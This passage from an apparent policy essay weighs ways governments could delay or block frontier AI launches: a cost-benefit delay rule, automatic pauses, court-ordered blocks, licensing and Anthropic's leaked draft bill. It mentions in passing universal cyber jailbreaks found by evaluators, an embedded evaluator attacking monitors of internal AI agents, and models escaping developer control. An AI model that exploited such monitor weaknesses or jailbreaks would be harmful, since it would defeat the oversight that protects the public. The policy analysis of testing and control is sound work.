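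The developer might launch even if it accepted all of the evaluator's numbers. In the cyber case, the delay averts $200 million of expected losses. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, delay saves it $20 million. If it also bears $60 million of the cost of delay, it is better off launching, although society as a whole is worse off.

The rule also supports a time limit. If a second ten days of delay raised *r* in the cyber case from 50% to 55%, it would avert another $20 million of losses but cost another $100 million, so the delay should end after the first ten days.

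Comparing costs is least useful for the worst risks. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to treating frontier AI like ordinary workplace hazards, because some mistakes, such as permanently losing control of AI, can't be undone. A very large *L* accounts for part of this objection. But if *L* has no limit, even the faintest suspicion justifies any delay. A law would therefore need a minimum standard of evidence as well as a comparison of costs.

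### Whether companies would keep taking part

If an evaluator's findings can block a launch, the developer has a reason to make findings less likely. It could decline to share a version without safeguards, or send the model a week before launch instead of a month. It could also stop giving testers helpful information, such as the safety monitor's reasoning that OpenAI shared with AISI. Engineers who suspected a weakness might no longer ask a government tester to look at it.

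Suppose new models have ten serious problems a year. When evaluators can only advise, they find eight, and developers fix six of those before launch. If evaluators can block a launch, developers have to fix every problem they find, but developers also share less information with them, so they find fewer. The blocking power then leads to more fixes only if evaluators still find more than six problems. If developers were already fixing seven of the eight, evaluators would have to find more than seven. So a blocking power can backfire more easily when developers already fix most of the problems evaluators report.

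The Fable 5 order offers some evidence of how companies react. After the order, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Anthropic instead offered officials more access. But Anthropic couldn't have escaped export controls by withdrawing from testing, because officials could have used them on a company that shared nothing. If a power applied only to models submitted for testing, a company could avoid it by not submitting its models.

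The most direct solution is to make testing compulsory. Amodei argued in June that Trump's order should require tests for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If testing stays voluntary, the power to stop a launch should at least cover every powerful model, tested or not.

Companies also need something in return for being open. A developer that shares its model 30 days before launch could face a pause of at most one week, while one that shares it in the last few days could face a pause of up to two weeks. Connecticut's new pilot programme for independent verification offers a different benefit. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which should help them defend themselves if sued.

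Withholding information shouldn't help a company pass. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion and explain what was missing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear an assessment will uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging. They recommend agreeing in advance on how evaluators will publish findings and respond if a court demands their records. Such terms could reassure a company that mainly fears surprises, although they wouldn't satisfy one determined to hide a problem.

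### A jailbreak reported five days before launch

Suppose CAISI reports a universal cyber jailbreak on a Wednesday evening, and the launch is due the following Monday. The developer needs three working days to change the safeguards, and CAISI then needs two to test them. Testing would finish on the Wednesday after the planned launch, so the earliest launch with a tested fix is Thursday, three days late.

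If CAISI can only advise, the company's executives decide whether to wait. They could block the specific attack by Monday, launch on time and let CAISI test the new safeguards while the public uses the model. Or they could accept the three-day delay, which seems the better choice when the problem is a universal jailbreak in a very capable model.

In the United States, CAISI's findings are officially advisory, but the Fable 5 order made that less credible. Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking* argues that, on paper, Anthropic should have felt free to release the model without explicit approval. A developer that rejects CAISI's advice now can't be sure the government won't take further action.

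Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that on November 30 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but did not propose a role for government or a way to enforce the limits.

Embedding evaluators inside the company could make their advice harder to ignore. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want each company to make a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings.

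In the invented case, an embedded evaluator could take the jailbreak to that employee on Thursday morning and, if necessary, to the board on Friday. The board could order a delay, but it wouldn't have to. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that the developer could end up setting the terms of embedded evaluation. Still, an outside evaluator who can walk into the safety team's office will probably hear about problems sooner than one who can't.

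### A short automatic pause

Alternatively, a finding above an agreed severity could automatically delay the launch for a few days. The developer would have to reply in writing, either accepting the finding and explaining the fix or giving reasons for disputing it.

During such a pause, a government evaluator could follow the process that Kalkar and colleagues propose for licensed private evaluators, called independent verification organisations. The evaluator would describe each serious problem and the evidence that would show it had been fixed. The company could then correct the problem or dispute it, and the evaluator would retest any correction and check that it hadn't caused new problems. A separate panel of evaluators would review technical disputes, and unresolved problems would stay on the record.

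Suppose the pause can last up to seven days from the planned launch date. The developer replies by Friday, CAISI finishes testing the fix the next Wednesday, and the launch goes ahead on Thursday. If the developer disputes the finding, the panel has until the Monday after the planned launch to decide.

But CAISI might find another jailbreak while testing the fix, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. A second full round of repair and testing would take five more working days, and the pause would end before it was finished. The developer could then launch with the unresolved finding on the record, unless officials had a stronger power to extend the delay.

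Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a model down first "and argue about it later", through a formal process that the company can quickly challenge in court. This makes sense when the possible harm is irreversible, but the company needs protection from a wrong or politically motivated finding. A separate panel would help, because CAISI's testers may answer to the same White House officials who are arguing with the company.

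The pause should also expire on time even if CAISI doesn't have enough testers free that week. Otherwise, a staffing shortage could block a launch.

### A block ordered by a court

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

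*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that a single court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Outside evaluators would assess developers' models every 180 days.

Hashim considers the draft too weak. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would cause to the developer, users and the public, which is *C* in the delay rule. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. That harm still matters indirectly, because Commerce has to prove the danger.

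In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared this power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replies that under American workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports a faster process than the one Cimino's critics think the draft provides.

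In the invented case, CAISI could alert Commerce's lawyers on Wednesday night, since it belongs to the same department. A private evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, so it could wait until Saturday evening. Either way, Commerce would have to persuade a judge by Monday that the jailbreak posed an imminent risk of a specific catastrophe. That would be hard if CAISI could show only that the model helped with malware and break-ins. The launch would probably go ahead. If Commerce won, the suspension would last 45 days unless the court ended it early, though the repair needs a delay of only three days.

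It is also unclear which other government powers would remain. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino says it wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the law wouldn't protect a company from another order like the one against Fable 5. If export controls no longer applied, officials would have to meet a much higher standard to suspend a model than they did in June.

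The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require very large developers to have Commerce-licensed evaluators assess them twice a year. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects that these evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

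Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act overall, but he thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Both bills would override some state AI laws, but by his account only Anthropic's would stop states from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. An assessment every six months does little about a jailbreak that CAISI finds on the Wednesday before a Monday launch, unless the assessment coincides with the finding. The finding would be more trustworthy if it came from a licensed evaluator, but someone would still need the authority to act on it before the launch.

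### A licence

Under a licensing system, a developer can't launch a model until an agency approves it. Anthropic had moved some way towards supporting this before its draft leaked. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against heavy-handed regulation.

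On November 30, Amodei went further and proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing the development of frontier models. Parekh explains that government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

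This power is much broader than the one in Anthropic's draft, because officials could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Parekh calls it "something close to a license to train". Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. That may explain part of the difference, but anyone negotiating with Anthropic could reasonably ask which version it would support.

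Under a licensing system, CAISI's Wednesday report would be enough to keep the agency from approving Monday's launch. If the agency accepted the fix as soon as CAISI had tested it, the developer could launch on Thursday. If the agency had no deadline, the developer might wait for weeks while officials looked for other problems. If a faulty copy of the model prevented CAISI from checking the fix, as happened to AISI with GPT-5.5, the model would stay off the market until someone corrected the copy.

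The main disadvantage of licensing is that it also delays launches with no serious findings. Suppose developers launch 20 major models a year and evaluators find a severe problem in four. If licensing adds ten days to each launch, the total delay is 200 days. A seven-day pause for the four models with problems would total at most 28 days. The extra delay could be worthwhile if the licensing agency caught dangers that other evaluators would miss, but it would have to catch quite a few.

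Large developers can also afford licensing more easily than small ones. In October 2025, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules, or the agency enforcing them, to serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but questions whether the company currently winning the AI race should help decide its pace.

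A rule can benefit a company and still be good for the public, so Anthropic's interest doesn't settle whether its proposals are right. The leaked draft also has a $500 million revenue test, which would presumably spare most start-ups the heaviest duties. The stronger evidence of self-interest is in the draft's lenient provisions, such as letting evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess. These would make it easier for every large developer, including Anthropic, to avoid a block, whereas Sacks's charge is about a company using regulation to hold back rivals.

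Congress may soon be more willing to pass such a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, will take control of both chambers in January 2027. In a poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. The poll doesn't show which of these powers people would want the government to have. Amodei's proposals have received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
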